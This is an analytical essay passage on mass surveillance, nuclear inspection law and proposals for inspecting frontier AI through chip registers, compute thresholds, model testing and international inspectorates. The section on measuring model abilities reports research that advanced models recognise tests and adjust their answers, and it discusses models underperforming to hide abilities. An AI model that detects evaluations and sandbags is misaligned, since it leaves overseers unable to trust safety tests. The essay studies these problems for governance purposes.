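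The philosopher Nick Bostrom took this worry much further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019), where he asked how societies could survive an invention that made mass killing easy.

### The vulnerable world argument

Bostrom starts by imagining a history in which anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, whereas the material for a real atomic bomb is difficult and expensive to make. A ban on physics research would have failed as soon as someone leaked or rediscovered the secret, and no government could have collected all the glass and batteries. Bostrom expects that attackers would have destroyed many cities.

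His argument has five steps:

1. If technology keeps advancing, some invention may let individuals or small groups kill people by the million.
2. A few people would use it, even at the cost of their own lives.
3. Ordinary police would not find enough of these people in time, and the threat of punishment would not stop them.
4. Governments could not rely on keeping the invention secret, removing its ingredients or improving people's motives.
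5. A single country that failed to control its population could endanger all the others.

Bostrom concludes that general protection against such inventions would need two things that no society has: policing good enough to stop almost every attack during its preparation, and global governance that can make every state provide such policing. He wants to prevent events at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

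The first step is the least certain, since nobody can know what remains to be invented. The second requires only that a tiny minority would carry out such an attack. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the penalty, which means more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

Bostrom also estimates that halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is between one and 10,000, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of would-be attackers changes the outcome only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. The chance of that is about 7.5 per cent (log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4).

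Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what sufficient policing might look like. Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and software analyses the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can speak to the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

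He does not recommend building it. He calls the truth of his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He accepts that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that even a system on standby would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He also says he cannot give an overall verdict because he has left most of the objections aside. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in some biological laboratories and a small number of closely monitored companies that make DNA to order.

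These reservations matter because a reason for surveillance can easily be outweighed. Suppose a monitoring system cut the chance of devastation this century from 10 to 5 per cent but raised the chance of a lasting tyranny by 6 percentage points. Anyone who thought the two outcomes equally bad should reject it. Nobody knows the real figures, and Bostrom's argument covers only the benefits of surveillance.

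### What nuclear inspections lend to the argument

The nuclear record partly supports Bostrom's hopes for agreements between governments. States have accepted limits on their secrecy, and he gives treaties some of the credit for keeping the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine. But he also imagines a world in which a nuclear first strike would be safe for the attacker, and proposes an inspection system with "whatever level of intrusiveness is necessary". The closest real example is the inspections in Iraq after 1991, when the country had just lost a war. Governments that voluntarily joined the Additional Protocol kept the right to protect secrets and, at many places, to offer inspectors an alternative to entry.

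The record of nuclear inspections gives almost no support for constantly watching whole populations. IAEA inspectors visit particular sites to account for a scarce material that every nuclear bomb needs. Bostrom's imaginary bomb is so dangerous because it needs no such material. Inspectors could not protect against it by tracking common items such as batteries, so governments would have to watch people.

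Watching people also requires much greater accuracy. Inspectors at a plutonium plant can accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years because they can measure again. A system that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 8 billion people each year would flag 400 million. If it caught 95 per cent of 8,000 would-be attackers, it would still miss 400, and to miss fewer than one it would have to catch about 99.99 per cent. Many false alarms in Bostrom's system would do little harm, since an officer could clear them up with a question. But Bostrom also expects that the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter after a few cities had been lost.

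The nuclear industry monitors some individuals. American power stations must vet and fingerprint staff who can enter sensitive areas without an escort, and test them at random for drugs and alcohol. National authorities impose these checks to prevent theft and sabotage. The checks are not part of the IAEA's safeguards, and they apply to people who chose the job and can leave it.

The nuclear precedent therefore suits Bostrom's partial measures much better than his Panopticon. A company that makes DNA to order resembles a nuclear fuel factory, since both use specialised equipment at known sites. Whether AI can be controlled in a similar way depends largely on its hardware.

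### Search warrants for international inspectors

The Additional Protocol extended inspections to private companies that had never handled uranium, such as makers of centrifuge parts. *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch 2004) describes this as essential to stronger safeguards but a potential cost to industry. These inspections also raised a constitutional problem in the United States.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, and a treaty cannot remove that protection. In a 1957 case about military trials of American civilians abroad, four Supreme Court justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country could free the government from the Constitution. IAEA inspectors are not American officials, but they would need American officials to get them into a building if its owner refused.

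The Supreme Court had also considered inspections that begin without suspicion. In 1967 it ruled that a San Francisco tenant could turn away a housing inspector who had no warrant. But it also made such warrants easier to get, since the city could obtain one without evidence about the particular flat if it had reasonable standards for choosing which buildings to inspect. In 1978 the Court took the same approach when an Idaho plumbing and electrical company refused to admit a workplace safety inspector.

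Congress applied this reasoning to nuclear inspections in a law of December 2006. Under *22 USC 8121*, the IAEA may not make these visits without the US government's authorisation. Officials then notify the site's owner in writing of the visit's purpose, the reason for choosing the site and the inspectors' names. The U.S. Code allows the owner or whoever is in charge to withhold consent "for any reason or no reason".

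If the owner refuses, the government can ask a federal judge for an administrative search warrant. It must show either probable cause to believe that a report required under the protocol is wrong and that the site contains evidence of this, or that it chose the site under a reasonable general plan with specific, neutral criteria. A city may choose buildings for housing inspections in a similar way. The rules of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) commit it to seeking a warrant when an owner refuses. *22 USC 6725* sets up a similar procedure for chemical weapons inspections.

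The law makes an exception for visits at two hours' notice or less to other buildings on a nuclear site where inspectors are already working. Officials may make these visits without consent or a warrant, but only as far as the Fourth Amendment allows. Courts have allowed warrantless inspections in a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing. A licensed reactor site is more likely to fit that category than an ordinary machine shop.

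An owner can therefore delay an inspection but probably can't prevent it. The judge must issue the warrant promptly if the government's sworn statement meets the requirements, and normally hears only the government's side. Anyone who then obstructs the visit faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day. Still, officials must list in advance what they will search and seize, and they may not inspect personnel files, prices or research data unless the protocol requires it.

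This reasoning would be hard to extend to Bostrom's tags. The housing case shows that American law allows some home searches without suspicion, but each search has a stated purpose and ends when the inspector leaves. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of a person's phone location records. A tag would collect far more than that from everyone, all the time. Bostrom recognises the conflict but argues that if one person could cause a pandemic that killed billions, a state that refused such monitoring because of a constitutional right to privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community".

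### What the American government kept closed

The American protocol covers civilian activity and lets the government exclude anything that it alone judges to be of direct national security significance. The government planned to use this power to stop inspectors from taking environmental samples at current and former weapons sites. When it does admit inspectors, it can restrict what they see on national security grounds, a right that non-nuclear-weapon states do not have.

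This makes sense as a non-proliferation measure. The United States can legally have nuclear weapons, so inspectors have no secret bomb programme to find there. Hirsch expected visits to American sites to help the IAEA develop methods for use in other countries.

These inspection rules are a poor model for monitoring people. The owner of a private workshop can delay inspectors until a judge issues a warrant, while the government can keep them out of a nuclear weapons factory on its own authority. If governments ran Bostrom's system on similar terms, they would watch their citizens closely but exempt the official programmes most capable of killing millions.

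### Deudney's warning about despotism

The political scientist Daniel Deudney has argued for decades that the means of protecting people from nuclear weapons can also threaten their freedom. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024), he argues that nuclear arsenals make states "monarchic and despotic" and less accountable to voters. He adds that policing against nuclear terrorism erodes individual rights, which he calls a "liberty fallout".

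The argument about arsenals is that an attacked country may have only minutes to launch its missiles before it loses them, so it gives one leader the power to decide. Van Buuren, in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), compares this to emergency rule that never ends, since a nuclear war could start at any time. The Harvard scholar Elaine Scarry similarly believes that nuclear weapons have excluded Congress and the public from decisions about war, according to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014).

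Van Buuren finds this claim partly wrong, because only retaliation requires a quick decision. In 1985 the United States estimated that if Soviet forces attacked Europe, it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first, which is long enough to consult Congress. Governments could therefore share some of the power to launch nuclear weapons and keep fewer secrets. Van Buuren still concludes that full democratic control is impossible, because nobody can recall a nuclear strike and most of the people it would harm have no vote in the country that launches it.

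Van Buuren also acknowledges the case that nuclear weapons protect democracy. They may have saved democracies from constant conventional wars and the militarism that such wars can bring. In *Liberal democracy and nuclear despotism*, Doyle argues that a liberal state faces a dilemma, because using nuclear weapons to defend its constitution violates parts of that constitution.

A world government that took over all the weapons might be even worse for liberty. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, summarises Deudney's two objections. The first is that a world state could become a tyranny that nobody could resist or escape. The second is that it is unnecessary, because states usually build strong central governments to face outside enemies, and a world state would have none.

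*On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (Deudney, 2016) suggests that countries should bind one another with increasingly strong restraints while they reduce and slow down their nuclear forces. In the 2024 chapter, the plan begins with a worldwide inventory of plutonium and enriched uranium, which together would roughly fill a school gymnasium. Countries would dismantle their deployed weapons and keep the means of rebuilding them at protected sites that they would monitor together. No single leader could order a nuclear attack, and any member could withdraw from the union.

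Deudney's plan contains a reply to the fear that inspection leads to despotism. Van Buuren, drawing on Deudney's earlier work, notes that greater threats from abroad put more pressure on a democracy to give up some of its checks on power. If inspectors reassure a country about its neighbours, its government has a weaker excuse for secrecy and emergency rule. A duty to admit inspectors can therefore protect liberty, provided that it stays limited to weapons and their materials and that neighbours accept it too.

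The evidence for this reply is suggestive at best. Argentina and Brazil became democracies before they opened their plants to joint inspections. Germans and Japanese do gain from having no national leader who can start a nuclear war, but their countries rely on American weapons, so that power lies with a president they cannot vote for. The NPT is also far from reciprocal, and it leaves the five nuclear-weapon states with the concentrated power that worries Deudney.

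Craig doubts that the nuclear powers would ever accept Deudney's plan. He argues China, Russia and other rivals of the United States would see it as American domination under another name. He cites the American military chiefs of 1946, who thought even a "99% guarantee" against Soviet cheating would not be enough. The objection is strong against complete nuclear disarmament but weaker against inspecting civilian plants, which most states have accepted without a world government.

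### Who consents when a government signs

Officials signed the American protocol in 1998, the Senate approved it in March 2004, Congress passed the law on warrants in 2006, and the protocol took effect in 2009. A company could lobby at each stage and insist on a warrant at the end. North Korea's government could give equally valid consent under international law, although its citizens had no way to object.

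Even in a democracy, the people inside a building may have no say in whether it is inspected. The law requires consent from the owner or whoever is in charge, who decides for everyone working there. This matters little when inspectors want to count uranium or swab a wall. It would matter much more if they wanted to record the workers, because an employer can agree to open a factory but has no authority to waive its employees' privacy.

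The same limit applies to governments. An elected parliament can reasonably require companies to open their accounts and workshops, since it represents their owners and can change the rules later. Its authority over private conversations is much weaker, and constitutions protect some rights even from elected majorities. A minority that the majority distrusts would have the most to fear from surveillance but few votes to stop it.

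People who dislike their country's rules can sometimes leave, though moving is expensive and other countries may not admit them. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* warns that a world government would remove even this option. The World Government Research Network's *Can a World State Remove the Threat of Nuclear* discusses political theorist Luis Cabrera's argument that global security institutions built in a hurry could provoke regions to secede and respond with repression. This problem would be severe for Bostrom's system, because in his worst case a single unmonitored country could be fatal to everyone.

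### Whether a permanent duty can bind later generations

Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that laws should expire after 19 years unless the next generation renewed them. The NPT has had no end date since 1995, and most people now living under it were children or not yet born when their governments joined.

The strongest defence of a permanent duty to accept inspections is that the danger also lasts. Half of any stock of plutonium-239 will still exist after 24,000 years, so later generations will inherit the material even if inspections end. They can also end the inspections by leaving the treaty, as North Korea did, so staying in is some evidence that they still consent. That evidence is weak where leaving would bring sanctions or war.

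A system for watching people would be harder to end. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that an "architecture of surveillance" would be difficult to dismantle once a government had built it. People who wanted to abolish it would have to organise while under surveillance. Deudney can offer members of his union a right to withdraw, but Bostrom's worst case would not allow one. Rolling 25-year terms, which Malaysia and others proposed for the NPT, would let each generation reconsider such a system, but its protection might then lapse while the danger remained.

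## What an AI inspectorate could check, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed that an international body like the IAEA should oversee the most powerful AI projects. The body would inspect AI systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. The Pope and the UN Secretary-General were among those who made similar proposals that year, according to the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield adds that critics attacked the idea before anyone had worked it out in detail.

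In 2024 Belfield proposed an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI with countries that lacked it. A separate treaty would cover the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Only countries whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips, much as the NPT makes exports of nuclear equipment depend on safeguards. The agency would start by checking what companies had published, then try remote monitoring, and send auditors to data centres last.

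The 2025 draft treaty against premature superintelligence goes much further. It would halt the most dangerous AI development, cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and track chips to enforce the cap. Researchers wrote both plans, and neither has the backing that the American government gave the Baruch Plan in 1946.

### Bills and a voluntary accord in the United States

American politicians have concentrated on inspecting companies at home. In June 2026 members of Congress circulated a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require large developers to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). On 23 July Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced its oversight provisions as the FRONTIER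 Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this fast for Congress on any subject.

The White House preferred a voluntary agreement. At the end of September, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Trump also created a task force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its chairs and the companies agreed on the first deadlines on 3 December, though the accord is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

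The most intrusive of the new proposals is the SAFE AI Act, from the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. They announced an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. Beyer's office released a draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with its two main competitors:

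| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block a dangerous model | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before any advanced model's release | New Senate bill from the Democrat Adam Schiff |
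| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards | Trahan has revised the July bill, and Obernolte has not joined the new version |
| White House accord | Auditors that the companies hire | Nothing binding | First deadline on 31 December |

Under the SAFE draft, evaluators would test a model before its developer used it internally, as well as before release. The internal test matters because a company can use a powerful model for its own research months before the public hears of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use that power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue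 emergency orders almost at once.

Evaluators also need enough time and staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point in June about a framework that would require CAISI to test models before release. Under the framework, CAISI could not stop a release, and a company could release its model if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. An understaffed agency would miss its deadlines and so have no effect. The institute also suggested that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, since there are only about five leading developers.

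None of these proposals would limit American sovereignty, because American officials or auditors would be inspecting American companies. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the national regulator that licenses power stations. Other governments would have little reason to trust the results. American evaluators could do what Euratom's inspectors do in Europe, but an outside body would still have to check their work, as the IAEA checks Euratom's.

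### What researchers have taken from the nuclear record

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It groups them by subject into the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Writers on domestic regulation were the most optimistic. They recommended established practices from nuclear power, such as requiring developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a fixed limit. Writers on international institutions were more doubtful.

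Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers precise terms for competition between armed rivals and a reason to avoid plans that, like Baruch's, seem to lock in one country's lead. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once made similar ones about uranium.

This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't show that inspecting AI would work, since the history could be valuable as a warning that the older method would fail. Hatz also left out works that discussed the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case, so the 43 included works are a poor guide to how many experts accept the comparison.

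### Which IAEA tools could carry over

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, sets aside the question of whether to create an "IAEA for AI" and examines the agency's methods one at a time. Krawec lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state and looks for a counterpart to each in AI development and in computing hardware. The ratings take account of how hard a tool would be to build, whether one country or group could do it alone, who would want it, and how soon it could be ready. Krawec discusses three of the tools in detail:

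| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | News, research papers, patents, shipping records and model announcements in one place | High, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent |
| Voluntary reports from states | Extra disclosures by developers about computing power, incidents, audits and safety tests | Medium, because companies publish some of this already but would have to agree to more |
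| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of the chips and other equipment in each data centre | Low, because an authority would need the power to demand it |

The easiest tools would reveal the least about a developer that wanted to hide something. The IAEA's database gathers new material twice a day. Software estimates each item's relevance, and analysts check the results. Such a system might have drawn attention to the press reports about Iraq in the late 1980s, but inspectors would still have had no right to enter the buildings. An AI database would be good at tracking data centres that companies had announced but poor at finding others.

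Voluntary reports have a similar weakness. Since 2019 developers have increasingly published "system cards", which describe a model's abilities, risks and test results, but the company decides what goes into them. Krawec suggests that governments could get companies to disclose more by warning that legislation will follow if they disclose too little.

The low rating for hardware lists seems too pessimistic if national governments are willing to act. A data centre's operator already knows what equipment it has bought, and its government could require a list by law. Krawec instead assumes that an international body would have to demand the lists, and no such body exists. Checking that a list was complete would be harder, and safeguards in Iraq failed at this step.

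Krawec's most useful recommendation is to compare several kinds of evidence. A developer that filed a false hardware list would also have to keep it consistent with its suppliers' sales, its electricity use and whatever inspectors measured on site. The Additional Protocol's export reports allow the same kind of comparison.

### Uranium, chips, weights and algorithms

An AI developer needs chips and an algorithm, the method by which the model learns. During training, the chips repeatedly adjust billions of numbers called weights until the model performs well. The finished weights are, in effect, the model. An inspector could do different things with each:

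| | Count | Copy | Hide | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Yes, though bulk plants have measurement errors | No | Small amounts are easy to hide, but processing leaves particles | Yes, with swipes and chemical analysis |
| Chips | Yes, one at a time | Very few companies can make the best ones | A few thousand are much easier to hide than a huge data centre | Inspectors can test individual chips and their records of use |
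| Weights | Only the copies that inspectors know about | Yes, perfectly and at almost no cost | Yes, on a portable drive | Testers can question a model if they have access to it |
| Algorithms | No | Yes, and staff can remember the main ideas | Yes | Only by reading code or interviewing staff |

Chips are in some ways easier to inspect than plutonium. They have serial numbers and don't collect as powder inside equipment, so an inspector could account for them much as the IAEA counts fuel assemblies at a reactor. Chip supply is also more concentrated. Belfield found that each item on the main list of nuclear-related equipment had between six and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips depended on one to three companies. A register could therefore record chips at the factory, before they reached a country that might want to hide them.

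But nobody has kept such a register from the start, so a government that wanted to limit chips would first have to find the ones already sold. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a customer called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of any diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips sent there, according to Hashim and colleagues.

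Chips also leave less evidence than uranium. Hatz, drawing on earlier research on computing controls, notes that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. A swipe from the floor of an empty hall can show that someone enriched uranium there years ago, but no similar test would show that the hall once held a cluster of chips, or what they computed. Inspectors would need records from the time, so a loss of continuity of knowledge could be even harder to repair.

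Weights have no close nuclear equivalent. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium, whereas running a stolen model requires only chips, and far fewer of them than its developer needed to train it. After a company publishes the weights or loses them to a spy, inspectors can no longer control the model by watching the data centre where it was trained.

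Algorithms are even harder to contain. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, points out that Soviet spies stole secrets from Los Alamos despite wartime security, and he expects the key ideas in AI to leak at a similar rate even from an equally guarded laboratory. Most inspection plans therefore start with chips, the only part of the process that a government can count, delay at a border or switch off.

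### How long a hidden cluster would need

Regulators often measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Belfield writes that by 2024, 10²⁶ operations had become a common threshold for extra scrutiny. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about a fifth of that.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they run at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4). They reach 10²⁶ operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

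If the company hid 1 per cent of the chips from inspectors, those 1,000 chips would need 100 times as long, or almost eight years, to complete the run. An inspectorate that could account for 99 per cent of the chips would therefore have a good chance of preventing a secret run of this size. Plutonium accounting has to be far more accurate, because a thousandth of the 8,000 kg that a plant processes in a year is enough for a bomb.

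The advantage shrinks as algorithms improve. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. If the number needed fell by two-thirds each year, an assumption chosen here for illustration, the hidden chips would catch up quickly:

| Years of better algorithms | Operations needed for the same ability | Time with 100,000 chips | Time with 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
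| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10 days | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 days | 11 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1 day | 3.5 months |

At that rate of progress, a cheater would finish soonest by waiting about two years for better algorithms and then training for about eleven months. A limit on chips would therefore delay the cheater by a little under three years, rather than the eight it would take if training started at once. The delay would be longer if the treaty also slowed research on algorithms, but inspectors would find that much harder to verify.

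Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold, but supporters of inspection disagree about this. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, says the threshold should move so that it always covers high-risk development, even when this takes less computing power. That implies lowering it as algorithms improve. Belfield expects the threshold to rise, so that it affects only a few of the largest systems. A rising threshold would exempt small companies but eventually let them train models that were once considered dangerous. Lowering it would keep those models under control, but after three years in this example it would apply to anyone who could use 1,000 chips for a few months.

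The most advanced projects are hard to conceal because of their size. Belfield cites a projection that the largest training run of 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ operations and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. But Belfield accepts that the case for controlling chips weakens if algorithms improve greatly or developers learn to train one model across many sites. With training spread out, each site would draw less power and attract less attention.

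### Measuring what a model can do

Counting chips shows how large a model a company could have trained, but not whether the model can design a virus or break into a power grid. Finding that out requires testing the model, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the comparison with the IAEA fails here. Tony Rost, its author, observes that an inspector can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as skilled as the plant's operators, but thinks an evaluator must be about as capable as a model to judge its abilities.

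The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 raised a similar concern about people, predicting that inspectors would fall behind the engineers they were watching. IAEA inspectors avoided this problem by measuring nuclear material and mostly not assessing scientific skill. AI evaluators have to assess skill because it is what makes a model dangerous.

Tests can also show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Suppose a model gives a usable answer to a dangerous request once in 1,000 tries, on average. Testers who try 500 times have a 61 per cent chance of never seeing one (0.999⁵⁰⁰). They would need about 3,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, while a million users trying once each would get about 1,000. The testers must also think of the right request. A clean environmental sample is weak evidence for much the same reason, but inspectors at least know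 from physics which particles to look for.

Unlike uranium, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Rost cites research in which advanced models detected with up to 80 per cent accuracy that they were in a test, and says such models adjust their answers. Full access to a model's weights doesn't solve this problem, because nobody can yet reliably determine its abilities from them. Making tests compulsory by law would achieve little if a model could hide an ability from its examiners.

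Rost's objection is strong, but it applies to some tests more than others. An evaluator who couldn't write a piece of attack software can still run it and see whether it breaks into a computer. Evaluators can also use other AI models for help. The problem is worst where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it, or where the model has an incentive to underperform. An inspectorate could therefore conclude with some confidence that a model was dangerous, but with much less confidence that it was safe.

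Evaluators also need access to the models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but Rost points out that it depends on the companies' co-operation and cannot require changes or stop a release. The SAFE draft would give American evaluators access and let the Commerce Secretary block a model, but it would not make the tests more conclusive.

### Baker's case and the critics

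Baker's report makes the most detailed argument that AI inspections are feasible. It covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips, which would be checked mainly through devices built into the chips that record how they are used. Baker compares each likely difficulty with one that governments overcame in nuclear arms control. The locations of data centres may be sensitive, for example, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Baker also estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less.

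For these comparisons to hold, engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing the user's data, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early so that they could expand it after a crisis. The history of safeguards supports starting early. The discoveries in Iraq led to stronger rules partly because an agency already existed to apply them.

Baker's claim that the strongest inspection systems have had no known major failures makes the nuclear record look better than it is. The strongest non-proliferation system is a comprehensive safeguards agreement with an Additional Protocol, and states can decline the protocol. Syria built its reactor without one, and Iran had stopped applying its protocol by the time the IAEA lost track of Iranian uranium. The system's good record is partly due to which governments chose to accept it. An AI treaty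 would have the same problem unless the countries with the most to hide also joined.

Critics say AI changes too quickly for treaties. The Additional Protocol took about four years to prepare. If AI abilities change every six to 24 months, as one Uppsala team estimates, two to eight generations would pass while such a text was written. Governments could reduce the delay by putting thresholds and test methods in an annex that a board could amend, as the IAEA's Board can amend the protocol's equipment lists. But they would be accepting rules they had not yet seen, and many governments refused much smaller extensions of the IAEA's powers.

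Private ownership is a weaker objection, because companies own much of the nuclear industry too and the Additional Protocol already covers private firms. But governments built the first reactors and bombs and knew how they worked. With AI, officials may have to learn from a company what there is to inspect.

Commercial secrets are a more serious problem than they were in 1967. If an inspector had leaked part of a centrifuge design then, a competitor would still have needed years of engineering to use it, whereas an inspector who learned a better AI training method could describe it in an afternoon, and the competitor could try it on chips it already owned. A company might therefore lose more from one leak than from years of interrupted production.

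The technical remedy is to let inspectors measure how heavily a chip is being used without learning what it is computing. Brazil's covered centrifuges follow the same principle. In a scheme that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. An idle chip can solve it in time, so a late solution suggests that the chip is busy with an unreported training run. The test works only for chips that the auditor knows about, and someone must still visit to make sure that the operator hasn't tampered with them.

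The hardest objection is that an AI treaty would have to bind rival powers. Under the NPT, the countries with the most advanced weapons accepted almost no compulsory inspection, but an AI treaty that exempted the United States and China would be of little use, since their companies build the most powerful models. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz summarises, argue that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. They see no such shared understanding about AI.

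Belfield replies that the main governments already agree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that testing will provide better evidence of how serious the threat is. That evidence may help, but a government could also conclude from it that the technology is too valuable to share or restrain. In 1946, governments knew the danger of nuclear weapons and still failed to reach an agreement.

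### Who should inspect

Two research teams at an Uppsala University workshop in April 2026 drew on a database of 99 inspection and monitoring arrangements from arms control treaties made between 1959 and 2015. In 58 of the 61 arrangements between two countries, the countries inspected each other. An international organisation did the inspecting in 18 of the 38 arrangements among more than two countries.

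Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, conclude that a worldwide AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, because hundreds of countries can't all inspect one another and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politics. They would model the institution on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has long experience with private industry, and would not give the job to the IAEA.

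Most of the monitoring in the plan would be remote. The inspectorate would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with whatever data companies volunteered. Staff would visit the largest data centres routinely and others when the data looked odd. International organisations have used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries inspecting each other have, which suggests it suits an international inspectorate.

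Their most original idea is to have a sufficiently strange pattern of computing trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. This addresses a real weakness, since the IAEA hardly ever requests special inspections and governments hesitate to accuse a country with a powerful ally. But the data can show only that chips are busy, not whether they are training a medical model or a cyberweapon. False alarms would therefore be common, and each would give inspectors access to a company's most secret work. A government could also still refuse to let the inspectors in.

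Staffing would be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put an international inspector's pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The IAEA recruits from fields with fewer private employers. An AI inspectorate would train people the inspected companies wanted to hire, and inspectors who hoped for such jobs might be reluctant to offend those companies.

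*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments first oversee AI companies directly while laying the groundwork for an international inspectorate. International bodies ran only 21 per cent of all the arrangements in the study, but nine of the 13 for challenge inspections, in which one side suspects another of cheating. Governments therefore seem to have valued those bodies' credibility most when relations were worst.

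Direct oversight of companies, which the SAFE draft would establish, is the more practical first step, but the historical data do little to support it. Two countries that inspect each other can each retaliate if the other cheats or abuses its access, whereas a company can't inspect the government in return. The data also show only what governments chose, and they may have chosen arrangements that weren't effective.

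The most encouraging precedent for inspections between rivals is the 1987 American-Soviet treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Under it, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every lorry that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Their task was simple because a missile of the banned size could leave only in a vehicle large enough to hold it. AI inspectors would have a harder task, because model weights could leave a data centre through a cable.

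### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists doubt that rivals will ever allow such inspections and would rely on threats instead. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hatz explains that if each power can attack the other's critical AI infrastructure, neither should expect to build a superintelligence alone and use it to dominate. A rival that saw such a project coming could, for instance, corrupt the project's software or damage its data centre.

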